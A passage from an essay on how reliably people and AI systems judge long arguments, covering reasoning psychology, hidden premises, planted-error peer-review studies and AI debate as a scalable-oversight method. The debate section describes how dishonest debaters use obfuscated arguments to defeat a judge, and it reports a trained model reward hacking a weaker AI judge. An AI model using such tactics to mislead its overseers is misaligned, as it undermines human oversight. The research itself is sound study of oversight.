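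People discounted the advice just as heavily when told to answer as quickly as possible, which suggests that they did not need time to think of reasons for their own view. Trouche and colleagues call this default "vigilant conservatism" and attribute it to the vigilance that Mercier and Sperber expect of listeners. The participants saw no arguments, so the experiments show only how much people resist advice from someone with no special standing before they hear an argument for it.

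The resistance may depend on having committed to an answer. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people who had not yet formed an opinion weighed other people's opinions largely without bias. A referee might therefore judge a paper more fairly before taking a position on its question, but specialists usually already have a position on questions in their own field.

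### The case that people evaluate arguments poorly

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Mercier and Sperber's theory in 2011 along with commentaries by other researchers, several of which disputed the claim that ordinary people are good at evaluating arguments. Harrell (2011), in *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments*, argued that people without specific training do all three poorly. Untrained college students can usually find the conclusion of a simple argument, but without prompting they are poor at identifying its premises and how these support the conclusion. People also tend to mistake harmless repetition for circular reasoning, and their view of which side has the burden of proof depends on who speaks first. Wolfe (2011), in *Some empirical qualifications to the arguments for an argumentative theory*, concluded that people are prone to fallacies and evaluate arguments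 less well than they could.

Another commentary objected to the evidence on the other side. Persuasion researchers had found that strong arguments convince people more than weak ones, but they had chosen the "strong" arguments because earlier participants found them convincing, so their results show only that two groups of people react alike. The same worry applies in part to the political arguments, although the researchers who used them also had independent reasons for calling an argument bad, such as circularity.

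Mercier and Sperber attribute poor performance on standard reasoning tasks to the lack of an argumentative context. This could explain much of the evidence here, since someone who rates a paragraph on a screen has nobody to question and nothing to decide. The explanation is reasonable, and results from group discussion support it. But it also limits how far the theory applies to expert review, since specialists mostly read manuscripts alone.

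Low motivation probably doesn't explain all the poor results either. Harrell points out that many of the studies in which training improved reasoning were done in college courses, where students' grades were at stake. Her objection is more encouraging for expert evaluators than for ordinary ones, since experts have had years of training. However, the studies she cites concern training in how to analyse arguments, which is different from training in a subject.

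### Should prior belief count?

Calling the influence of belief a bias assumes that readers should ignore their beliefs when judging an argument, which Bayesian psychologists dispute. Deans-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford's 2007 model implies that prior belief should have a sizeable effect on how good an argument seems. For example, a doctor who reads a competent case for homeopathy has good reason to suspect that something is wrong with it before finding the mistake.

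Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, defines an argument's strength by how much it should change a person's belief. This depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If an argument has a ratio of 3, someone who gave the claim a 90% chance should move to about 96%, and someone who gave it 10% should move to 25%. The second person would still think the claim is probably false, although both would have responded correctly to the same argument.

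If people rate an argument by how convinced they are after reading it, supporters should give higher ratings. But if they rate it by how much it changed their minds, the supporter in this example should give the lower rating, because the supporter moved 6 points and the sceptic moved 15. If they rate the likelihood ratio, the two ratings should be equal. The 2025 replication asked participants to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which is closest to rating the likelihood ratio, so the simplest Bayesian defence does not apply to their answers.

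A better defence is that readers also disagree about the premises. In the third original experiment, the inconsistent arguments for the left and the right used nearly the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics. Hedrih reports this as confirmation that belief, not the text, drove the ratings. But a reader who finds the left-leaning sentences more credible or more important can reasonably think the whole set supports the left-leaning conclusion. So the result shows that belief affects ratings, but it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

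Biased ratings also don't necessarily lead to biased changes of mind. In a study co-authored by the cognitive scientist Seana Coulson, people rated political arguments according to their existing beliefs, but their views did not become more extreme after reading them. Their opinions changed roughly as Bayesian principles would predict.

Using prior belief causes a problem for expert review even when it is rational. A referee who recommends a paper partly because its conclusion already seemed plausible is reporting an old opinion along with a judgement of the new argument. An editor who treats the recommendation as entirely new evidence counts the old opinion twice, and if five referees share that opinion, the editor may make this mistake five times.

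### Evaluators who already agree

The syllogism experiments give a rough estimate of how strongly a sympathetic reader's approval indicates that an argument is valid. On average across the three experiments, weighted by number of students, students accepted 89% of valid and 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 56% of valid and 10% of invalid arguments when it was unbelievable.

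| If an argument has a 50% chance of being valid | Reader believes the conclusion | Reader disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is valid after the reader accepts it | 55% | 85% |
| Chance that it is invalid after the reader rejects it | 71% | 67% |

Approval from someone who already believes the conclusion is therefore almost no evidence here that an argument is sound, while approval from a disbeliever is strong evidence. A believer's rejection is worth taking seriously. These numbers come from students and logic problems, and nobody can calculate similar numbers for political arguments without knowing which of those arguments are sound.

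Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and tried harder to refute them. Readers who agree with a conclusion will presumably find fewer of the flaws in a long argument for it, and adding more readers who agree may not help much.

An editor could look for reviewers who disbelieve the conclusion, but the students also rejected 44% of the valid arguments whose conclusions they disbelieved. Asking such reviewers for specific objections would be safer than asking for a verdict, because other people can check the objections. A sympathetic reviewer may still be useful for comparing two arguments for the same conclusion. If belief raises the ratings of good and bad arguments equally, as it seemed to in most of the political experiments, it doesn't change which argument is rated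 higher.

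## Theory: what length and unstated premises do to checking

A reader who already agrees with a conclusion may not look hard for flaws. But even a neutral and careful reader has trouble with a long argument, because accepting an argument takes more work than rejecting it. She can reject it as soon as she finds one fatal flaw, but to accept it on its merits she has to check every step that the conclusion depends on. This difference hardly matters for the argument that the ball costs 5 cents, which has about two steps.

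### Two hundred steps and one flaw

Suppose an argument has 200 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one contains a fatal flaw. A reader has time to examine 40 steps. If she examines the step with the flaw, she recognises it 95% of the time. With no clue where to look, her chance of finding it is

(40 ÷ 200) × 0.95 = 0.19

So she misses the flaw 81% of the time, although she is nearly perfect at judging single steps. In a five-step argument, she would find it 95% of the time. Even that 95% is optimistic, since reviewers in experiments with planted errors have missed far more than 5% of them.

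More time would help a reader find a flaw, but it would also give her more chances to object to correct steps. Suppose she wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps. She would then accept a sound five-step argument 95% of the time (0.99⁵), but a sound 200-step argument only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰) if she read all of it.

| Argument of 200 steps | She examines 40 | She examines all 200 |
|---|---|---|
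| Chance that she finds the flaw, if there is one | 19% | 95% |
| Chance that a sound argument escapes objection | 67% | 13% |
| Chance that the argument is sound if she has no objection (50% beforehand) | 55% | 95% |
| Chance that it is flawed if she has an objection (50% beforehand) | 58% | 53% |

If the reader examined 40 steps and found nothing wrong, her approval raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to about 55%, as a believer's approval did in the syllogism experiments. Her approval after a full reading is strong evidence, but she will seldom give it, even to a sound argument. The mere fact that she objects is almost no evidence that the argument is flawed.

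A reader's objections become useful once somebody checks them. A full reading of a sound argument produces two mistaken objections on average, and an author can often answer two objections in an afternoon. If the author and the reader can settle each objection correctly, the mistaken ones are discarded and the 95% chance of finding a real flaw remains. Settling an objection correctly is easier when it points to a division by zero than when it disputes a premise.

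The calculation assumes that the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere and that the reader's mistakes on different steps are independent. Real arguments and readers usually differ from these assumptions in ways that help. If a specialist recognises 150 of the steps as standard results and the flaw is among the other 50, examining 40 of those gives her a 76% chance of finding it. Summaries can help too. Suppose the argument has ten sections of 20 steps, and the summaries let her pick two sections with a 60% chance that the flaw is in one of them. Examining those two then gives her a 57% chance of finding it. But a flaw can lie in a standard result that the author has misapplied, and an author who has overlooked a problem will probably leave it out of the summary.

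Mistaken objections are also likely to cluster, because a reader who misunderstands a concept will object wherever it appears. If the 200 steps use ten concepts, each in 20 steps, and she has a 1% chance of misunderstanding each concept, she will raise no objection to a sound argument 90% of the time. Therefore 13% is close to a worst case for that error rate.

Knowing the right answer beforehand would help even more, as it did in the bat-and-ball problem, but nobody knows the right answer to a new question.

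Several readers can share the work. Five readers who each examine 40 steps at random would find the flaw 65% of the time. If each takes a different fifth of the argument, they would find it 95% of the time. But dividing the argument works only for flaws that lie within a single step. Two steps can each be plausible alone but contradict each other. There are 19,900 pairs of steps, and fewer than 20% of them fall within the same reader's fifth. If the contradiction is in any other pair, the readers would miss it because none of them would see both steps.

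### Premises that nobody wrote down

A reader can examine every step of an argument and still miss a hidden assumption. Suppose the conclusion needs 201 premises and the author wrote down 200, because the last one seemed too obvious to mention or never came to mind. All 200 can be true, yet one step does not follow without the missing premise. The reader has to judge that step using her own background knowledge, and if she makes the same assumption as the author, it will seem to follow. Giving her more time or adding readers with the same training does not solve this.

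The philosopher Imre Lakatos described how mathematicians discover such assumptions in *Proofs and Refutations*, which appeared as a series of articles in the 1960s and as a book in 1976. It is a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. The class discusses a formula that Leonhard Euler announced in 1750 for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces, then

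*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In the 1810s Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that works roughly as follows:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat, as if it were made of rubber. Since one face is gone, it remains to show that *V* − *E* + *F* = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change.
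3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so again the total does not change.
4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Anyone who tries these steps on a cube or a pyramid will find that they all work. But at about the same time, the Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published three kinds of exceptions to the formula.

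| Solid | *V* | *E* | *F* | *V* − *E* + *F* | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | The surface is in one piece |
| Cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | No face has a hole in it |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | No tunnel runs through the solid |

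The second solid has a face shaped like a ring. A line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge adds an edge without dividing the face in two, so the second step of the proof fails. For the other two solids, the first step fails because what remains can't be stretched into a single flat network. Cauchy may have been thinking only of ordinary solids without holes or hollows. If so, his reasoning was sound for those solids, and the missing premise was a description of them.

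Lhuilier could find these exceptions without going through the proof line by line. He credited a friend's crystal collection, and minerals do sometimes contain one crystal inside another. Testing the conclusion against an unusual solid only requires counting its corners, edges and faces. An exception shows that the proof is flawed, and people can then look for the step that fails. Johann Hessel found the hollow cube again twenty years later, apparently because Lhuilier's exceptions were not widely known.

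Counterexamples did not end the dispute at once. Some of Lakatos's characters reply that a hollow cube is not a real polyhedron and keep adjusting the definition to exclude each new exception, as some mathematicians had done. But everyone could agree on how many vertices, edges and faces the hollow cube had. In conceptual alignment research, a critic can describe an imagined AI system for which an argument fails, but others may deny that such a system could exist, and there is no similar count for both sides to agree on.

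Formal proof partly solves the problem of unstated premises. A computer proof checker would have rejected Cauchy's first step, because it accepts only stated premises. But it cannot check whether the formal definition of "polyhedron" matches what people mean by the word, so the definitions can still contain hidden assumptions.

If hidden assumptions cause many of the errors in expert arguments, readers will evaluate those arguments better than authors do mainly when the two have different background beliefs.

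### Obfuscated arguments

A knowledgeable critic can make a long argument easier to judge by telling the reader where to look. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems this way when their work is too complex for people to check. Two systems debate in front of a human judge. One defends an answer and divides its argument into parts, and the other, the critic, picks a part to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to check. If each round halves the argument and the critic always picks the half that contains the flaw, eight rounds can narrow 200 steps to one.

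In theory, debate greatly reduces the judge's work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that if a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute an answer, the judge has to inspect at most log *s* + 3 bits of the debate about it. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. But this counts only the judge's work, and someone still has to know where the flaw is.

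In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested the idea with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, such as what happens to a ball on a string. At first, debaters who defended wrong answers could get away with being vague. The researchers then required debaters to state separate claims and answer questions about what they meant. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that nobody can locate the flaw, even when both debaters know there is one.

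Making such an argument doesn't require much skill. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything. He doesn't need to know which of his claims are false, so the other debater can't get him to reveal it.

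An example from arithmetic shows how someone can know that an argument is flawed without knowing where. If *p* is a prime number greater than 2, then dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. Suppose an opponent argues that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 5 divides it and no number from 6 to 9 divides it. (Larger numbers don't matter, because if 91 had any divisors other than 1 and itself, at least one would be below its square root, about 9.5.) You know that one of these two claims is false, but the test doesn't show which, because it doesn't identify the divisors of 91.

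You could factor 91 by trying small numbers, and you would soon find that 7 divides it. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. Tests like the one above show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. An opponent can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. A critic who could reliably pick the false claim in every round would have factored the number.

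The critic can therefore say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Whichever claim the judge checks will almost certainly be true even if the argument is flawed, so the check will rarely show whether the critic is right.

Barnes and Christiano do not think a judge would be fooled in this case. The honest debater could point out that factoring is known to be hard and checking the test is comparatively easy, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence for the test than for the opponent's argument. In the physics debates they found no such difference, because the honest arguments were long too. They wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be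 at least 99% sure of a detail to side with the honest debater.

Honest arguments get this long partly because experts rely on concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise points out that even when an AI system can judge a short version of an argument, the version that people can judge may be too long for the system to write out.

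This applies to human experts even when nobody is dishonest. A specialist refereeing a long paper may be sure it is wrong because its conclusion conflicts with much else that she knows, like a doctor who reads a competent case for homeopathy. The editor may publish a bad paper if he insists that she name the faulty step, but accepting a referee's word without one could let a stubborn referee block a good paper.

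### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2026, first published in 2025 and since corrected). A prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover and estimator divide that claim further, and a human judge checks the last one. If the prover is right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains points in proportion to the size of the error. If it is wrong, it loses points.

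Suppose the prover offers 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator says that the conclusion is false and that each claim has a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim, says that 99% is too low and sends it straight to the judge, she gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 points in the other. On average she gains nothing, so the estimator loses no points by admitting that he doesn't know where the flaw is.

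The estimator could respond to a sound argument in the same way. If all 100 claims are true, he can still give each a 99% chance and deny the conclusion. The prover then earns only 0.01 points for showing that one of his estimates was too low. An honest prover is therefore guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that these errors change the verdict on the main claim is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. A chain of 100 necessary claims has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each claim may be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

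Other arguments are much more stable. Suppose people agree to believe a claim if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover says that 66 of them do. For the claim to fail, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so a critic who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a bad paper, and ρ is about 4. If he checks ten at random and judges each correctly, he will find at least one bad paper about 96% of the time. But if the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn it, and the critic has to check all 50.

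Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a positive score against any estimator if her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every smaller claim in it. Their other main result is that if the prover is dishonest, some estimator can keep the prover's average score low without using much more computing effort than she does, even if her argument is obfuscated. Unstable arguments therefore create a risk of rejecting the truth but not of accepting a falsehood.

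These results leave open how many important questions have stable arguments. The second result concerns averages over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular one. It also shows only that a suitable estimator exists, because the proof's procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers. The effort in the proof grows in proportion to 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each round, so the factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The judge also has to be right about the last, small claim, and systematic human errors could break the guarantee.

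An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers, who are now coauthors, found and corrected the error. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the last could easily accept a faulty definition like this one.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. The critic may reject an argument outright if its conclusion is too sensitive to single claims. Otherwise he picks a claim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure without knowing which claims are false. The method works on each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

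An argument with three levels, 99 claims under each claim and a ρ of 4 throughout has almost a million claims at the bottom. A single run of this debate exposes a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs are enough to expose it 95% of the time.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it learns about the claims only by asking for verdicts on them one at a time. For a simple chain of 200 necessary claims, a checker who asks for 40 verdicts is at most 20 percentage points more likely to accept a sound chain than a suitably chosen flawed one. The reader who found the flaw 19% of the time was already close to that limit. To do better, she needs more than verdicts on single claims, such as knowledge of where mistakes usually occur or an argument that can survive a few errors.

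Authors can sometimes provide the second of these by giving several separate lines of evidence for a conclusion. It is less clear that this protects against hidden assumptions. Both methods require everyone to agree on a rule for getting from the smaller claims to the larger one. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify the rule, but Cauchy's readers would probably have approved his rule.

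### Experiments with debates

The early experiments on AI debate used long texts, but the judges did not read them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that judges were more accurate after a debate between two people who had read the text than after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI models as debaters. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

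These gains are large, but the 30 human judges evaluated a short exchange about a text, not a long argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps less when judges can see the text. This suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding the relevant passages.

In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with all the information available to the judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. This fits poorly with Mercier's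 emphasis on dialogue, although AI judges may differ from people.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) also used AI judges and found that more capable models judged debates better. This is encouraging only as long as judges improve as fast as debaters.

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, the length of critiques biased an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But when critics had no word limit, their critiques grew longer and they won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts.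 The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which they admit can be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

In the most relevant recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two AI models, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser produced no improvement. When groups of judges combined their answers by weighted voting, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

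Debate helped people overcome mistaken beliefs, which counts in favour of Mercier and Sperber's theory. But guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and more than four in ten individual judges were still wrong after reading the debate. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so the judges had only about 600 words to evaluate.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. The earlier *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used questions without accepted answers, mostly moral dilemmas. AI debaters won more often when they defended positions they had favoured before the debate. But when another model compared their arguments side by side, it rated the arguments for the opposite positions as better. Without right answers to compare against, the researchers could not say which measure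 was the better guide to the truth.

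## Experiments with errors in specialist papers

Journal referees regularly evaluate long specialist arguments. To test how well they do this, researchers have planted errors in papers and counted how many the referees report. The researchers know where the errors are, so they can score the referees even if nobody knows whether the paper's conclusion is true. The detection rate is the share of the planted errors that a reader reports.

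### Reviewers at medical journals

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers, and all the reviewers received all three over the course of the study. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of academic publishing.

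On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Haste is not an obvious explanation, because the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in this trial spent nearly two hours on a paper.

Some reviewers did much better than others. For the first paper, the number of errors found per reviewer had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. So the reviewers must have differed in skill, in effort or in how much they wrote down.

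After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a training session, another worked through a self-taught package, and a third had no training. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The training was short, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of years of experience.

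The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation. Randomised trials assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike, and this fails if someone can influence who gets which treatment. Anyone trained to read medical trials knows to check for this. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. This suggests that reviewers may struggle to find errors in new theories, for which they have no standard list of things to check.

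An earlier *BMJ* trial had similar results. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn described it in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* (1997) and published it in full the next year. They put eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had accepted, sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five.

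Knowing who had written the paper made no significant difference to how many weaknesses these reviewers found, and neither did having to sign their reports. One group believed it was doing an ordinary review and did about as well as the others, so the low numbers are probably not due to reviewers taking an experiment less seriously than real work.

Also in 1998, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues published *Who reviews the reviewers?*, for which they had sent an emergency medicine journal's reviewers a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who responded found about a third of the major errors, and 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions. This is more worrying than missing a detail, because the main point of evaluating an argument is to check whether its conclusion follows.

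How closely reviewers check a paper also seems to depend on its conclusion. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment by Emerson, Warme and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. The researchers wrote two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its methods lower scores. Specialists reading whole papers were therefore more lenient towards a positive result, much as students had been more lenient towards syllogisms with believable conclusions. It is unclear whether the reviewers believed the positive result more or just found it more interesting.

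### Contradictions in a published trial

*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published study of stem cell treatment for heart failure that already contained at least 39 discrepancies, so the researchers did not need to plant any. They define a discrepancy as two or more statements or results that cannot all be true. The stem cell study had passed peer review, and the journal had re-examined it after critics complained and let it stand.

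Many of the discrepancies require only arithmetic to find. One table gave a share of 200 patients as 18.1%, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5%. Another listed a change in oxygen uptake of −29.3 millilitres per minute, although uptake fell from 1546 to 1539, a change of −7. Some patients were also recorded as attending examinations after they had died or dropped out of the study.

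The researchers approached people at conferences and workplaces in seven countries and asked them to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. The 260 participants missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. The most successful reader found 26. The discrepancy noticed most often was a significant difference in heart function between the two groups at the start, and 82% of readers missed it.

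Half of the 260 participants were medical students, and those who reported their reading time spent a median of 20 minutes, far less than the *BMJ* reviewers. Only 30% later described searching both main tables for discrepancies, and many had looked at what the results meant instead. A careful specialist would presumably do better, but perhaps not by much, since participants who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

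People were much more critical once the researchers had shown them the discrepancies. Only 22% of those who then answered a question about the paper's conclusion seemed to think it was correct. The others may have been deferring to the researchers, who obviously thought poorly of the paper. But they could check for themselves that 1539 is 7 less than 1546, which suggests that the readers' main difficulty was finding the discrepancies, not judging them.

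A discrepancy does not always damage the argument. Cole and colleagues point out that an impossible percentage can have an innocent explanation, such as missing data for a few patients. So a reader who ignored the decimals and considered whether the treatment worked was not necessarily reading badly.

### How many reviewers it takes

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer independently has a 29% chance of finding an error, *n* reviewers will catch it with probability 1 − 0.71ⁿ. Two reviewers would catch it 50% of the time, six 87% and seven 91%, so an editor who wants a 90% chance needs seven. To have a 90% chance of catching all nine major errors in a paper, the editor would need about 13.

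Even these numbers are too optimistic, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that 75% of reviewers find each of three errors, but only 6% find each of the other six. The average detection rate is still 29%.

| Reviewers | Chance of catching an error that 29% find | An error that 75% find | An error that 6% find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 75% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 94% | 12% |
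| 3 | 64% | 98% | 17% |
| 7 | 91% | over 99% | 35% |
| 38 | over 99% | over 99% | 90% |

Seven reviewers would almost always catch the three easy errors, but they would catch only about two of the six hard ones. On average, they would find 57% of the errors instead of 91%.

The heart study contains an extreme example. Doctors grade the severity of heart failure on the New York Heart Association scale, which has classes 1 to 4. The paper implied that one patient was in class −24.8, and none of the 260 readers noticed. If every discrepancy had been as easy to find as the average one, and readers had found them independently, the chance of all 260 missing a particular one would have been about 4 in a million. The detection rate for this discrepancy among such readers is probably below 1.2%. Even at 1.2%, an editor would need about 200 such readers for a 90% chance that at least one notices it.

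Adding similar reviewers therefore helps least with the errors that reviewers are most likely to miss. An editor would probably catch more errors by choosing reviewers with different backgrounds or asking each to check something different.

Large groups can still find discrepancies that a few dedicated people miss. Cole and colleagues had studied the heart paper at length and knew of 37 discrepancies before the experiment, but their readers found two more. The researchers argue that journals should give readers a place to pool what they notice, since each reader finds so few.

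### Missed errors and right verdicts

Counting the errors that reviewers report may underestimate how well they evaluate a paper. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, wrote in *Times Higher Education* that the journal had once inserted eight errors into a paper and that no reviewer had spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied that she had been one of those reviewers. She had told the journal that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listed three of them and offered to write more if the editors wanted it, but they never asked. She was sure many other reviewers had done the same, and objected that the journal treated reviewing as spotting errors when it should be a matter of interpretation and judgement.

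Smith answered that she had no evidence about the other reviewers and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong about them. He added that the *BMJ* had run several such studies and that some of the planted errors did concern interpretation.

Greenhalgh's objection is reasonable, but it probably doesn't explain most of the missed errors. If reviewers commonly stopped after finding enough to reject the paper, those who rejected it might be expected to report fewer errors than those who didn't. Schroter and colleagues found that they reported more. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified its biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. Reviewers who want a paper published also have good reason to list its errors, so that the author can correct them. And three flaws would have put Greenhalgh above the median of two, so most of her fellow reviewers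 reported fewer than she did.

Her other point, that a reviewer can reach the right verdict without finding every error, is more important. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine major errors will find at least one 95% of the time (1 − 0.71⁹), and one may be enough to reject the paper. The verdicts in the *BMJ* trial were much better than the error counts. After the training, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 84% and 92% of the two trained groups. In the study by Baxt and colleagues, 59% of reviewers recommended rejection, only 8% recommended acceptance, and the rest asked for revisions.

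But few real papers have nine major errors. If a paper has only one, the same reviewer will find it 29% of the time. Planting many errors gives researchers more to count but also makes the paper easier to reject. Evaluation probably matters most when a long argument is strong but has a single serious flaw.

The high rejection rates also don't establish that the reviewers can tell flawed papers from sound ones, because the same reviewers might have rejected the papers just as often without the planted errors. Reviewers for a selective journal may reject many sound papers. The experimenters could have measured how much the errors changed the verdict by sending the original version to half of the reviewers. Without that comparison, it isn't possible to calculate how much more one should trust a paper after such a reviewer approves it.

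### AI reviewers

Human reviewers might miss planted errors because nobody could find them by reading the paper. Experiments with AI reviewers make this explanation less likely, although they used different papers.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve AI systems on 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They had AI models plant 357 errors in copies of the papers, with at most four in each copy. The errors were in the mathematics, the numbers, the claims about other papers, and general consistency. They ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign on a minor term in an equation, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. The researchers gave the same models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions.

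| AI reviewer | Errors found in astrophysics | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short request | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37% | 51% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1% | 2% |

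Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models and has them run calculations and read the cited papers. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human-written reviews, mostly ordinary conference reviews, found almost no errors. Learning to write text that resembles a review evidently does not teach a model to find errors.

The best systems found 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors, so a reader who checked thoroughly enough could have found most of them. Results depended heavily on how a system checked the papers. When Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, received the short request, it just read each paper and replied, and it found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 programs to check calculations and found 61%. Cole's readers may also have been limited by how they checked, since most of them did not search both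 tables.

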